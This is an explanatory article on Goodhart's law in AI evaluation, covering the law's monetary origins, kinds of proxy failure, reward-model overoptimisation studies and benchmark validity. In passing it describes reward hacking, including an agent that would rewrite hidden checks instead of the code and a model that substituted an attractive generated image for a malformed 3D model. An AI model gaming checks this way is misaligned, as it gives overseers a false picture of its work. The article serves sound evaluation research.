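# Goodhart's law in AI evaluation: benchmark scores, AI judges and AI-generated summaries as proxies

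## What a benchmark is and what Goodhart's law says

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. The score is a proxy for ability in the field the tasks came from, such as law, chemistry or programming. Goodhart's law, an adage from monetary economics, is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." AI developers often treat scores as targets. They train models to raise them, use them to choose between versions and advertise with them. They have also handed part of the scoring to other AI systems, which now mark answers, summarise evidence and review research papers. It therefore matters how far a better score or a favourable verdict still indicates better work.

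### One test, from task to headline

Suppose a research group wants to know how good a model is at fixing software. The group builds a coding test called PatchTest from 200 bugs in public software projects. For each bug, the model gets the code and a user's complaint, and it has to change the code so that the complaint no longer applies. The model's skill at fixing software is the *target*, the quality an evaluation is meant to measure. The share of the 200 bugs that the model fixes is the *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the target.

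By choosing these bugs, the group has already assumed that they resemble the ones working programmers meet. That may be slightly wrong. Public projects keep tidy records, so the sample probably over-represents well-described bugs.

Next the model attempts the tasks. A language model can't open a file by itself, so software called the *harness* supplies the prompt, lets the model search the code and run commands, stores what it has done so far, and stops it after an hour. The output is a changed piece of code. The same model might have fixed far fewer bugs with a clumsier search tool or half the time, so anyone who credits the output to the model alone is assuming that the harness made little difference.

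A *grader* then turns the output into a score. It can be an answer key, a program, a person or another AI system. In PatchTest it is a program that runs a set of hidden checks and gives one point if the new code passes them all. The group infers that code which passes no longer has the bug. But a change can pass every check and break something that no check covers, and a sound repair can fail a check that is too narrow. The group may also want to know whether the repairs are readable. A program can't settle that, and engineers are expensive, so the group uses a second language model, called an *AI judge*, to mark each repair from 1 to 10. Relying on it means inferring that its marks agree with those an experienced engineer would give.

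The model passes on 140 of the 200 bugs, so its score is 70%. Anyone who treats 70% as a fact about the model, rather than about one run, is inferring that another 200 bugs of the same sort would give roughly the same score. If the bugs are independent draws from a large pool, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. A rival with 67% sits one place lower on the leaderboard, the public table that ranks models by score. Readers infer that the rival is worse at programming, but the gap is about as large as the standard error on either score alone.

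In the last step, somebody writes "this model can program". Programming also includes deciding what to build, talking a client out of a bad idea and keeping a system running for ten years, and PatchTest covers none of these. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Construct validity can be in doubt even when every earlier step went well.

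*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly training, selection or effort pushes the proxy upwards. There is hardly any while PatchTest is obscure. Once customers start asking about it, a developer may train on thousands of similar bugs, try twenty versions of a model and keep the one that scores highest, and have engineers tune the harness for weeks.

### Why anyone uses a proxy

Measuring the target directly is often impractical. For software repair, it might mean letting the model maintain real projects for two years and then asking their owners how it went, but by then the developer would have replaced the model. Other targets are even harder to measure directly. The soundness of a research paper may only become clear when other people try to build on it, and nobody wants to create a real emergency to learn how a model would behave in one.

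*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) puts the situation into notation. Someone, called the regulator, has a true goal G that gives a value G(s) to every possible state s of the world. The regulator doesn't know enough to act on G(s), so they use a metric M(s) and accept the states where M(s) ≥ c for some threshold c. In the coding example, s is a candidate model, M(s) is its PatchTest score, and c might be the 70% that a buyer writes into a contract. The buyer hopes that models that meet the threshold also score high on G.

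That hope is often reasonable, and drug regulators knowingly rely on it. Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)* describes how the American and European agencies license some treatments on "surrogate end points", such as a change in a biomarker, because data on the outcomes patients ultimately care about would take too long to arrive. Using a proxy makes these decisions faster, but it also makes them depend on the link between the biomarker and the patient's health.

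### Where the law comes from

Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968 as an expert on money. The Bank asked him to find out whether an equation could use incomes and interest rates to predict the demand for money, meaning how much money people and firms would hold. In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the equations looked quite stable, both for a narrow measure of money, M1, and for a broad one, £M3, which included interest-bearing deposits. Other economists at the Bank were also confident in the equations. Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* quotes an earlier Bank paper that described such equations as accurate enough "to be a useful guide for monetary policy".

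The Bank preferred £M3 as its main gauge. It also used Goodhart's results as one argument for giving up its direct limits on bank lending, since a stable equation would let it manage money through interest rates alone. The new regime began in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 bank lending and £M3 grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the equation failed within a couple of years of its estimation. Critics said that policy had simply been too loose. Goodhart agrees that it was too weak, but he attributes much of the failure to the change of regime itself. Banks were now free to compete for deposits, and they offered such high rates that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had just borrowed. Such loans would increase £M3 without anybody spending more.

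Meanwhile the equation for M1, which the Bank had not made its main gauge, kept working. Goodhart noticed a similar pattern abroad. The old equations became unreliable in most developed countries, and the equation for the measure the central bank had chosen almost always failed worst. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he acknowledges that an oil shock and a property boom and bust made any forecasting difficult in the early 1970s. Those shocks could explain why the relationships weakened, but they explain less well why the ones central banks had chosen weakened most.

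At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart jokingly presented the observation as "Goodhart's Law": "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He calls it a throwaway line based on "some limited empirical observation". *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, reports somewhat firmer evidence from Andersen's 1985 comparison of developed economies, in which the targeted measure of money related to the rest of the economy differently from the untargeted ones.

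The American psychologist Donald Campbell described the problem before Goodhart did. He presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974, and it came out as Campbell (1976) in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*. Under Campbell's law, the more officials use a number to make social decisions, the more people will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell's usual example was the school test, which can be a fair sign of achievement when teachers aim at general competence but loses that value when they teach to the test.

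The second half of Campbell's sentence, about damage to the process being measured, has no counterpart in Goodhart's. An indicator can become unreliable without much effect on what it measures, or its use can make the underlying problem worse. University of Bonn (2023) describes an example of the latter from colonial Hanoi, where the French government paid a reward for each rat's tail. Rats without tails soon appeared in the city, presumably because catchers had let them go to breed, and some people set up rat farms.

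The popular wording of Goodhart's law comes from two works on accountability. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the line its current form in *'Improving ratings'*, a paper about the auditing of British universities. She also argued that the more everyone is expected to do well in an exam, the less useful it is for distinguishing between candidates, a point that applies fairly well to leaderboards.

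### What the law does and does not claim

Strathern's sentence is memorable partly because it leaves out some of what Goodhart said. He wrote that an observed statistical regularity would *tend* to collapse when used for control, though the version in his memoir drops "tend". The law therefore applies when a relationship once held and someone tries to use it for control. It does not say that every measure used as a target fails, or that a rising score means that what it is supposed to measure is getting worse.

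Even Goodhart's more careful wording is too strong if taken literally. The economics writer Noah Smith, quoted in Unintended Consequences, offers hand-washing as a counterexample. Populations that washed their hands more had less communicable disease. Governments then put pressure on this relationship for control purposes, by making food workers wash their hands and teaching the habit in schools, and it survived. This is probably because washing removes germs whether or not anyone requires it. In Hanoi, by contrast, the number of rat tails handed in was only loosely connected to the number of rats killed.

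Goodhart's wording did not mention cheating either. Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart’s Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, write that the word "gaming" became common in economics and public administration only in the early 2000s, for behaviour that meets a target without serving its purpose. Their classic example is a Soviet cartoon, possibly apocryphal, in which a nail factory meets a quota set in tons by making one gigantic nail. The factory has neither lied about its output nor broken a rule. Much of what AI systems do on their tests is similarly hard to classify as cheating.

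Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of a Goodhart effect is the most useful for AI. They say one occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. Proxies also fail for other reasons, which this definition excludes. They sort Goodhart effects into four kinds (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial) by how the relationship breaks.

### Three faults that look alike

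People often say "Goodhart's law" of any benchmark they distrust, but PatchTest could mislead its readers in three quite different ways.

The score could be noisy. The model might score 70% today and 66% tomorrow, because its answers vary from run to run or because 200 bugs are too few. Testing on more bugs and repeating the runs reduces this error, which exists even if nobody has tried to raise the score.

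The benchmark could also measure the wrong thing. Perhaps most of the 200 bugs have one-line repairs, so the test mainly measures whether a model can find the right line. The score may then be stable, but repeating the run a thousand times would only measure the wrong thing more precisely. This problem, too, can arise without anyone optimising for the score, and fixing it requires a different test.

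The third fault develops over time, as an example with invented figures shows. When PatchTest comes out, the best model passes on 40% of the bugs. Experienced engineers review the passing repairs and accept 90% of them, so the model has truly fixed 36% of the bugs. After a year of optimisation, the best model passes on 80%, but the engineers accept only 60% of those repairs, because training has favoured whatever satisfies the checks. The score has doubled, while the share of bugs truly fixed has risen by only a third, to 48%. The test was good and the model did improve, but anyone who still assumes that 90% of passing repairs are sound will think the model has fixed 72% of the bugs.

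Goodhart's law describes only this last fault. Detecting it requires a separate check on the target, such as the engineers' reading here, both before and after the pressure began. Hood and Piotrowska describe the same difficulty in government accounts. When officials gain an incentive to report a figure as higher or lower, the values from before and after stop being comparable, because any change mixes a real movement with a change in reporting. If the incentive exists from the first day, the figure may be distorted from the start, and there is no period without the incentive to compare it with. This is a concern for benchmarks that developers try to top from the day of their release.

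These faults can combine. Noise does little harm in a single reading, but a developer who takes the best of twenty noisy scores will report a number that is too high. If a test measures slightly the wrong thing, optimising for it can raise the score without improving what the test was meant to measure. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, accordingly treats finding metrics closer to the true goal as just one of two connected problems, and holds that some forms of these faults are unavoidable in any metric.

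### Who acts on scores

How much this matters depends, as Manheim and Garrabrant say, on how hard people try to influence a score, and that depends on what they can gain from it. Developers use scores to decide which training method to keep and which version to release, so they apply most of the pressure directly. Buyers use scores to choose between products they don't have time to test properly. Investors treat leaderboard rank as a sign of who is ahead, and may give a small gap more weight than its sampling error warrants. Regulators may tie duties to a measured level of capability, which can give a developer a reason to want a lower score.

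In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart remarks that authorities who set a target like to show that they have met it, and may hold back from intervening when they see someone manipulating the result. A company that designs, runs and publishes its own evaluations is in much the same position.

Safety teams at AI companies use evaluations to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release, or whether it follows its instructions when it detects no monitoring. An inflated coding score in a sales claim disappoints a customer, but a falsely reassuring safety score can lead a company to release a model it should have withheld.

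## How optimising a proxy separates it from its target

In the PatchTest example, the share of passing repairs that engineers accepted fell from 90% to 60%. Several different processes could cause that drop, and they call for different remedies, so we consider Manheim and Garrabrant's four kinds of Goodhart effect one at a time.

### The four kinds

*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest form. A score is partly ability and partly error, so selecting for a high score selects for both. The highest-scoring of twenty models on PatchTest is probably good and was probably also lucky with these 200 bugs. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that no choice of metric avoids this, because every inexact metric diverges from the goal among the highest scores.

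In *extremal* Goodhart, selection reaches cases where the old relationship between proxy and target no longer holds. Suppose an AI judge gives longer explanations higher marks, which works well enough for explanations of one to ten sentences. A developer who selects hard for high marks may end up with forty-page explanations, a length nobody looked at when checking the judge. Sometimes the rule was always too simple and only seemed right over the observed range. In other cases the relationship changes at a boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit.

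*Causal* Goodhart comes from intervening on the system, whereas the regressional and extremal kinds need only selection. PatchTest scores tracked repair skill because that skill produced the passes. If a developer trains a model on the layout of PatchTest's complaints and the patterns in its checks, the score rises without the model getting better at repair. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking, which may weaken the agreement between two tests. It can happen even to someone who understands the system perfectly, as when a planner with an exact model of the wind changes the wind by building windmills.

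*Adversarial* Goodhart needs a second party with its own goals. A vendor who learns that a buyer's contract requires 70% on PatchTest can look for the easiest way to reach that score. Manheim and Garrabrant include Campbell's law in this category, along with the "cobra effect", their name for bounties like the one on rat tails in Hanoi. An AI agent that rewrites the hidden checks instead of the code would arguably belong in it too.

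The boundaries between these kinds are loose. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online critique, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some merit. Goodhart described a relationship that broke once the Bank relied on it, whereas picking the highest of several noisy numbers always selects partly for noise. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats the kinds as "candidate analogues, not diagnoses", since a symptom alone doesn't reveal its mechanism. The fall from 90% to 60% would fit any of them. To tell them apart, the group could rerun the winning model on fresh bugs to check for luck, or compare it with an otherwise identical model that never trained on PatchTest-like tasks to check for drilling.

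### Selecting on a score with ordinary noise

In the regressional case, a candidate's score is P = T + E, where T is its true quality and E is the error in the score. Suppose T and E are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and someone draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest P.

| Candidates (n) | Expected score P of the winner | Expected quality T of the winner | Gap |
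|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Quality is half the score in every row because T and E vary equally. In general, the winner's expected quality is its score multiplied by Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)), so if the error had three times the variance of the quality, expected quality would be only a quarter of the score. The gap between score and quality widens as n grows, so treating P as quality overestimates the winner by more and more. The winner's expected quality still rises with n, and roughly doubles from 10 candidates to 1,000.

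*Embedded Agency* (2019) accordingly calls this the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, with the advice "just use Bayes", which here means halving the winner's score. This correction requires an estimate of the error's size, and it changes only what people believe about the winner. If every candidate's error has the same spread, the same candidate still wins. The same arithmetic applies to the top entry of a leaderboard.

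The relationship between score and quality does collapse in this example. The correlation between P and T is 0.71 across all candidates, but only about 0.27 among the roughly one in 430 with P above 4, so the score is a poor guide to which of those candidates is better. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove that when quality and error are normally distributed, this correlation goes to zero as the threshold rises, while the expected quality keeps growing, a pattern they call "benign". A proxy can therefore meet Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of a Goodhart effect without any loss of quality.

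### Errors with heavy tails

Very large normal errors are extremely rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so enormous values turn up occasionally. Suppose quality T is still normal, but the chance that the error E exceeds x is 1/x² for every x above 1. Among 10,000 candidates, the largest T is then a little under 4, while the largest E is typically about 120. The candidate with the highest score is almost always the one with the largest error, and because the error is unrelated to quality, that candidate is about average. Choosing among a handful of candidates still helps somewhat, but the gain disappears as the number grows.

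Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an error independent of it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the average quality of items scoring above a threshold falls back to the average for all items as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no ceiling, the average quality of the selected items rises without limit.

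Developers who train a language model to earn a high score often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as a safeguard. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. If the score has heavy-tailed error, this safeguard can fail badly. A model could answer almost exactly as before but, roughly one time in x, produce an answer with an absurd score many times x. Its average score could then be as high as anyone likes, while its divergence stayed close to zero and its true quality was no better than at the start.

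Real reward models, which score answers by predicting what people would prefer, seem less alarming. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 ordinary chatbot answers with the open model Starling 7B-alpha and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. A chatbot that used the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would have gained only about 0.026 in average reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from its original behaviour. These results are reassuring about two small models of that period. The researchers warn that light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and that errors in practice are probably not independent of quality.

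Whether the error is independent of quality matters as much as how heavy its tail is. With independent heavy-tailed error, optimisation ends up useless. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls this the weak form of the law; in the strong form, optimisation does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed an example of the strong form by letting low quality make large errors more likely. As the score threshold rises, quality falls towards its minimum, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, which is the opposite of what a simple rule about tails would predict.

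### A rare output with a high score

Optimising a proxy can cause harm even without extreme values. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, all scored between 0 and 1.

| Output | How often the model produces it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
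| Exploit | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

This proxy looks reliable on ordinary outputs, where its correlation with quality is about 0.88. Suppose someone draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The average quality of the kept output is 0.74 at n = 1. It rises to 0.84 at n = 4, because good outputs usually score higher than mediocre ones, then slips to 0.81 at n = 10. At n = 100, the draw contains an exploit 87% of the time and average quality falls to 0.47, well below that of a random output. The check on ordinary outputs was accurate, but it gave almost no information about the 2% of outputs that are exploits, which determine the result when n is large.

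### The gold-model experiments of 2022

The best-known measurements of this rise and fall come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring how far a developer can optimise against a reward model before people start to dislike the results would take a huge number of human judgments, so the researchers replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" standard. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. The smaller models served as proxies, and the gold model's score stood in for true quality.

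They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model itself so that its answers earn higher proxy scores. To compare amounts of pressure, Gao and colleagues used the distance

d = √KL,

where KL is the divergence of the optimised model from the starting one. For best-of-n there is an exact formula, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. The proxy score kept climbing as d grew, while the gold score climbed and then fell. Two curves described the gold score R well:

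- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how much early optimisation raises quality, and β how quickly that benefit declines. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. The reinforcement-learning curve can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

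With invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, which is a divergence of 4 nats, or about 147 samples. The gold score there is 1, compared with 0.83 at ten samples. Past the peak the score declines slowly, to 0.95 at 1,000 samples and 0.66 at 60,000, and it would return to its starting level only at about 24 million. In this example, a developer who takes seven times the optimal number of samples loses about 5% of the gain, and the loss doesn't show in the proxy score.

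Under the normal model, quality always rises with the score, so Gao and colleagues concluded from the peak that something other than ordinary noise must be at work. They tentatively attributed the shortfall in early gains to regressional Goodhart and most of the β term to extremal Goodhart, as answers drift away from those the proxy learned from. Consistent with this, β shrank smoothly as the proxies got larger. More preference data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Starting from a language model with 6 billion parameters rather than 1.2 billion reduced the benefit of optimisation without moving the peak much. A KL penalty brought no measurable gain in quality at a given distance and worked much like stopping early.

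The main weakness of the study by Gao and colleagues is that it used a substitute for people. It measured the gap between a proxy and the labels the proxy learned from, but not the further gap between those labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

### What later tests add

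Some training methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on preference data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Graders are known to favour longer answers, but correcting for length did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse. The paper measured true quality as a win rate judged by GPT-4, which is itself a proxy.

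In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model design at a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 sampled answers per prompt. They wanted to know how the achievable gain depends on M, the number of preference comparisons used to train the proxy, a relationship that Gao and colleagues had not managed to describe cleanly.

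Their theory treats answers as draws from a normal distribution of quality with standard deviation σ, and gives a ceiling on the gain over the starting model:

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the prompt at hand. Two separate limits produce it. A model that moves only K nats can't raise the average of a normal quantity by more than σ√(2K). And M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the data can't reveal anything better than the best relevant answer among those, which lies at most about σ√(2 log 2pM) above the mean. Whichever limit is lower applies. If every answer were relevant (p = 1), going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the data ceiling from 3.9σ to 5.4σ, so a thousand times the data buys about 38% more.

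The experiments support the claim that returns to data are slow, but are less clear about the exact formula. As the amount of data, M, grew from 600 to 300,000, the best gold score reached with the smallest proxy closely followed √log M (R² = 0.992), while a linear fit in M was poor (0.571). Plain log M fitted nearly as well for that proxy (0.990), and slightly better than √log M once the researchers added noise to the labels. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, statistical tests favoured √log M.

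Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in step with log(pM). Moving less than this wastes information in the data, and moving more risks optimising the proxy's mistakes. The advice is hard to apply exactly because p is a stylised quantity that nobody measures directly, but it ties the safe amount of optimisation to how much the proxy's makers know. Like the 2022 study, this one used a reward model in place of people. It also reweighted sampled answers to imitate reinforcement learning instead of running it.

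### Does more optimisation always harm the target?

Optimising a proxy does not always end up lowering true quality, and the normal model is a counterexample. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways true quality can change as the pressure on the proxy rises: it can improve throughout, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline from the start. The paper attributes the decline to the winner's curse. In an auction, the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value, and in the same way, the proxy has probably overrated the answer it scores highest.

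They also offer a theorem that, for any bounded measure of quality, quality under best-of-n and similar methods either moves in one direction or turns exactly once as optimisation increases. As stated, this seems too strong. Suppose that, when all outputs are ranked by proxy score, the bottom 90% are useless, the next 9.9% are good, almost all of the top 0.1% are exploits, and the very top one in 100,000 are good again. Best-of-50 then returns a good output about 95% of the time, best-of-10,000 about 10%, and best-of-a-million nearly always, so quality rises, falls and rises again. The result would hold for best-of-n if quality changed direction at most once as the proxy score rose. Many graders may well meet that condition, but a developer can't be sure that a rise or fall in quality will continue.

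The grader often determines whether optimisation keeps improving true quality or eventually reduces it. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) compares selection by a verifier that executes the work with selection by one that has learned to predict correctness. With execution, true quality rose steadily to 0.83. With the learned verifier, it peaked near 512 samples and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, while the verifier's own score kept rising. The steady rise is partly a result of the setup, since a sound verifier by definition accepts nothing wrong. The paper's claim that reality is a reward that "cannot be gamed" is also too strong, because PatchTest executes code too, and a repair can pass every check and still break something.

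*Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote the rules in an AI agent's harness. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the optimiser used an exact check of whether the agent had completed its tasks, and it found real improvements. In WebShop, a simulated online shop whose reward is easier to exploit, it found no general rule worth accepting and left the harness unchanged. These results cover only one optimiser and two environments, and a stronger search might still accept rules that exploit WebShop's reward.

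Optimisation can also raise a proxy score while leaving the target roughly unchanged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an experiment by Wahi in which software searched for better prompts. One change raised the measured agreement of a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, mostly by copying the expected wording, but the model became no more precise at identifying defects.

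### When it is safe

Some errors in a proxy are harmless however hard anyone optimises it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the example of a proxy that is wrong by the same amount everywhere. It still ranks every output correctly, so the highest score still goes to the best output. Errors do damage when they change the ranking, and under heavy selection only the ranking near the top matters. A guarantee against every kind of optimisation is much harder to get. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues that a non-trivial proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all ways of behaving as the true reward does.

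More realistic conditions offer weaker protection. Optimising a proxy is reasonably safe when its errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, or when the optimisation pressure stays within a range where someone has compared the proxy with the target. It also helps if the only way to raise the score is to raise the quality. However, whether errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality depends on the high-scoring outputs, and a test on ordinary outputs includes few of those.

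In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) analyse an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximises a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. If nearly all outcomes are close to worthless, and the designer has supplied too few bits of information about which ones are good, the agent does worse than one that knows nothing and acts more or less at random. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces valuable outcomes. Because the analysis of perfect optimisation concerns a limit, it doesn't show how strongly a particular reward can be optimised before outcomes get worse.

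A developer would therefore like a warning before the peak. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, proposes tracking the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window of training, and treats a drift towards zero as a sign of trouble. But such a drift may not mean trouble, because in the normal model the correlation can fade among highly selected outputs while their quality is still improving. The paper's other measure looks more useful. It fits the ratio between proxy gains and true gains over the first tenth of training, then checks whether later proxy gains exceed what that ratio implies. This excess stays at zero in the normal model, but would grow beyond a peak like the one Gao and colleagues found.

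Both measures require developers to assess true quality throughout training, which few could afford. A cheaper option is to have people rate a small sample of outputs at several levels of optimisation pressure, and to stop optimising when the ratings no longer improve.

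## What a benchmark score can show about capability

Human ratings of outputs at several levels of optimization pressure show whether a proxy is drifting from its target, but not how close the two were to begin with. Inferring ability from a score therefore requires a separate argument.

### Four premises

Inferring an ability from a benchmark score relies on four assumptions, each of which has failed in practice: the tasks are a fair sample of the ability, the grader correctly identifies success, the test conditions resemble the conditions of use, and no shortcut earns the same score.

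Even excellent questions can be a poor sample of the skill being tested. Many developers test models on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that contestants sit such exams without calculators, so the setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles large numbers, which is hard for language models.

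A grader can miss a model's success, as a comparison in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) suggests. Desai and colleagues ranked models on 14 tests that HELM, a large evaluation project, had also used. Four of the tests asked for free text and gave credit only for an exact match with the answer key. The two sets of rankings had an average correlation of only 0.25 on those four tests, against 0.74 on the other ten. The likely reason is that HELM showed the models worked examples first and Desai and colleagues did not, so scores partly depended on whether a model happened to use the expected format. These correlations are very rough because only three models appeared in both datasets.

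Test conditions can also become less realistic over time. OpenAI built GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, to represent economically valuable work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) found that about 5% of GDPval tasks assume a date that has now passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025 as though that period were still in the future. A model with web access can look up what happened, which no analyst could have done at the time.

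Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an architecture project in which the client wanted photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 took a shortcut by making an attractive picture with an image generator, while the 3D model it supplied was malformed and had no surface textures. Anyone who looked only at the picture would have credited GPT-5.5 with modelling skill.

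Of these failures, strict formatting lowers the score, while hindsight and shortcuts raise it, so a plausible score may contain two large errors that offset each other.

### What benchmark builders check

Bean and colleagues also examined how often benchmark developers defend such premises. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both a benchmark and a language model. GPT-4o mini screened out all but 522. Then 29 experts removed the papers that were still unsuitable and coded the remaining 445.

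The coding scheme had 21 items covering the phenomenon that a benchmark is supposed to measure, the task, the metric, and the claims the benchmark's builders make. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

Most of the papers (78.2%) define the phenomenon they aim to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions are contested, as with "harmlessness". Many benchmark builders combined several methods of choosing tasks. In 55.2% of cases, they at least partly mapped out a space of possible tasks and deliberately picked items from it. In 17.1%, they drew at least some items at random, and in 12.3% they used only datasets that were easy to get. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Some evidence of construct validity appears in 53.4% of the papers.

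Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Readers of the others would have to work out for themselves whether a small gap between two models, such as 70% and 67% on PatchTest, could be due to chance.

A benchmark can be valid even if its builders never argued that it was. The coding was somewhat subjective. On 46 papers that two people coded separately, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This probably affects a judgment like "contested" more than the question of whether a paper contains a statistical test. The review counts papers, so a benchmark that nobody ran after publication weighs as much as one that regularly appears in product launches.

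Only 31.2% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting. That seems to me the most serious gap, because such a comparison can expose a false assumption that nobody had considered.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

SWE-bench Verified is the real counterpart of PatchTest, with 500 issues from 12 open-source projects. As Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes it, the model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the repair. A program then runs two sets of tests on the model's patch: some that failed because of the bug and should now pass, and some that passed before and should still pass. (Later audits found faults in the tests themselves.)

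METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, compared this grader with the people who would have to approve a patch in practice. For its *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

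Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a raw rate of 34% into an adjusted 50%. After this adjustment, the automated score was still higher than the acceptance rate by an average of 24.2 percentage points (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before it. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

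Some of the rejected patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem. Better instructions might well prevent the first two faults, and METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable patches. The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after comments. The patches that did not fix the problem undermine the benchmark more, because the grader had counted them as fixes.

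A 24-point gap could have existed since the benchmark's release, so it is not by itself evidence of Goodhart's law. The trend is more relevant, and automated scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance (standard error 5.5). The difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1) among models that were the best available at release, and it changes sign in one of the three projects.

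Even a solid trend of this kind would be ambiguous. Suppose maintainers always accept exactly half of the passing patches. If the test score then rises from 40% to 80%, acceptance rises from 20% to 40%, and the gap doubles from 20 to 40 percentage points even though maintainers still accept half. A Goodhart effect would lower the *share* of passing patches that maintainers accept, as in the PatchTest example. METR's breakdown of rejections shows no clear sign of this. The step from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for instance, mostly improved code quality.

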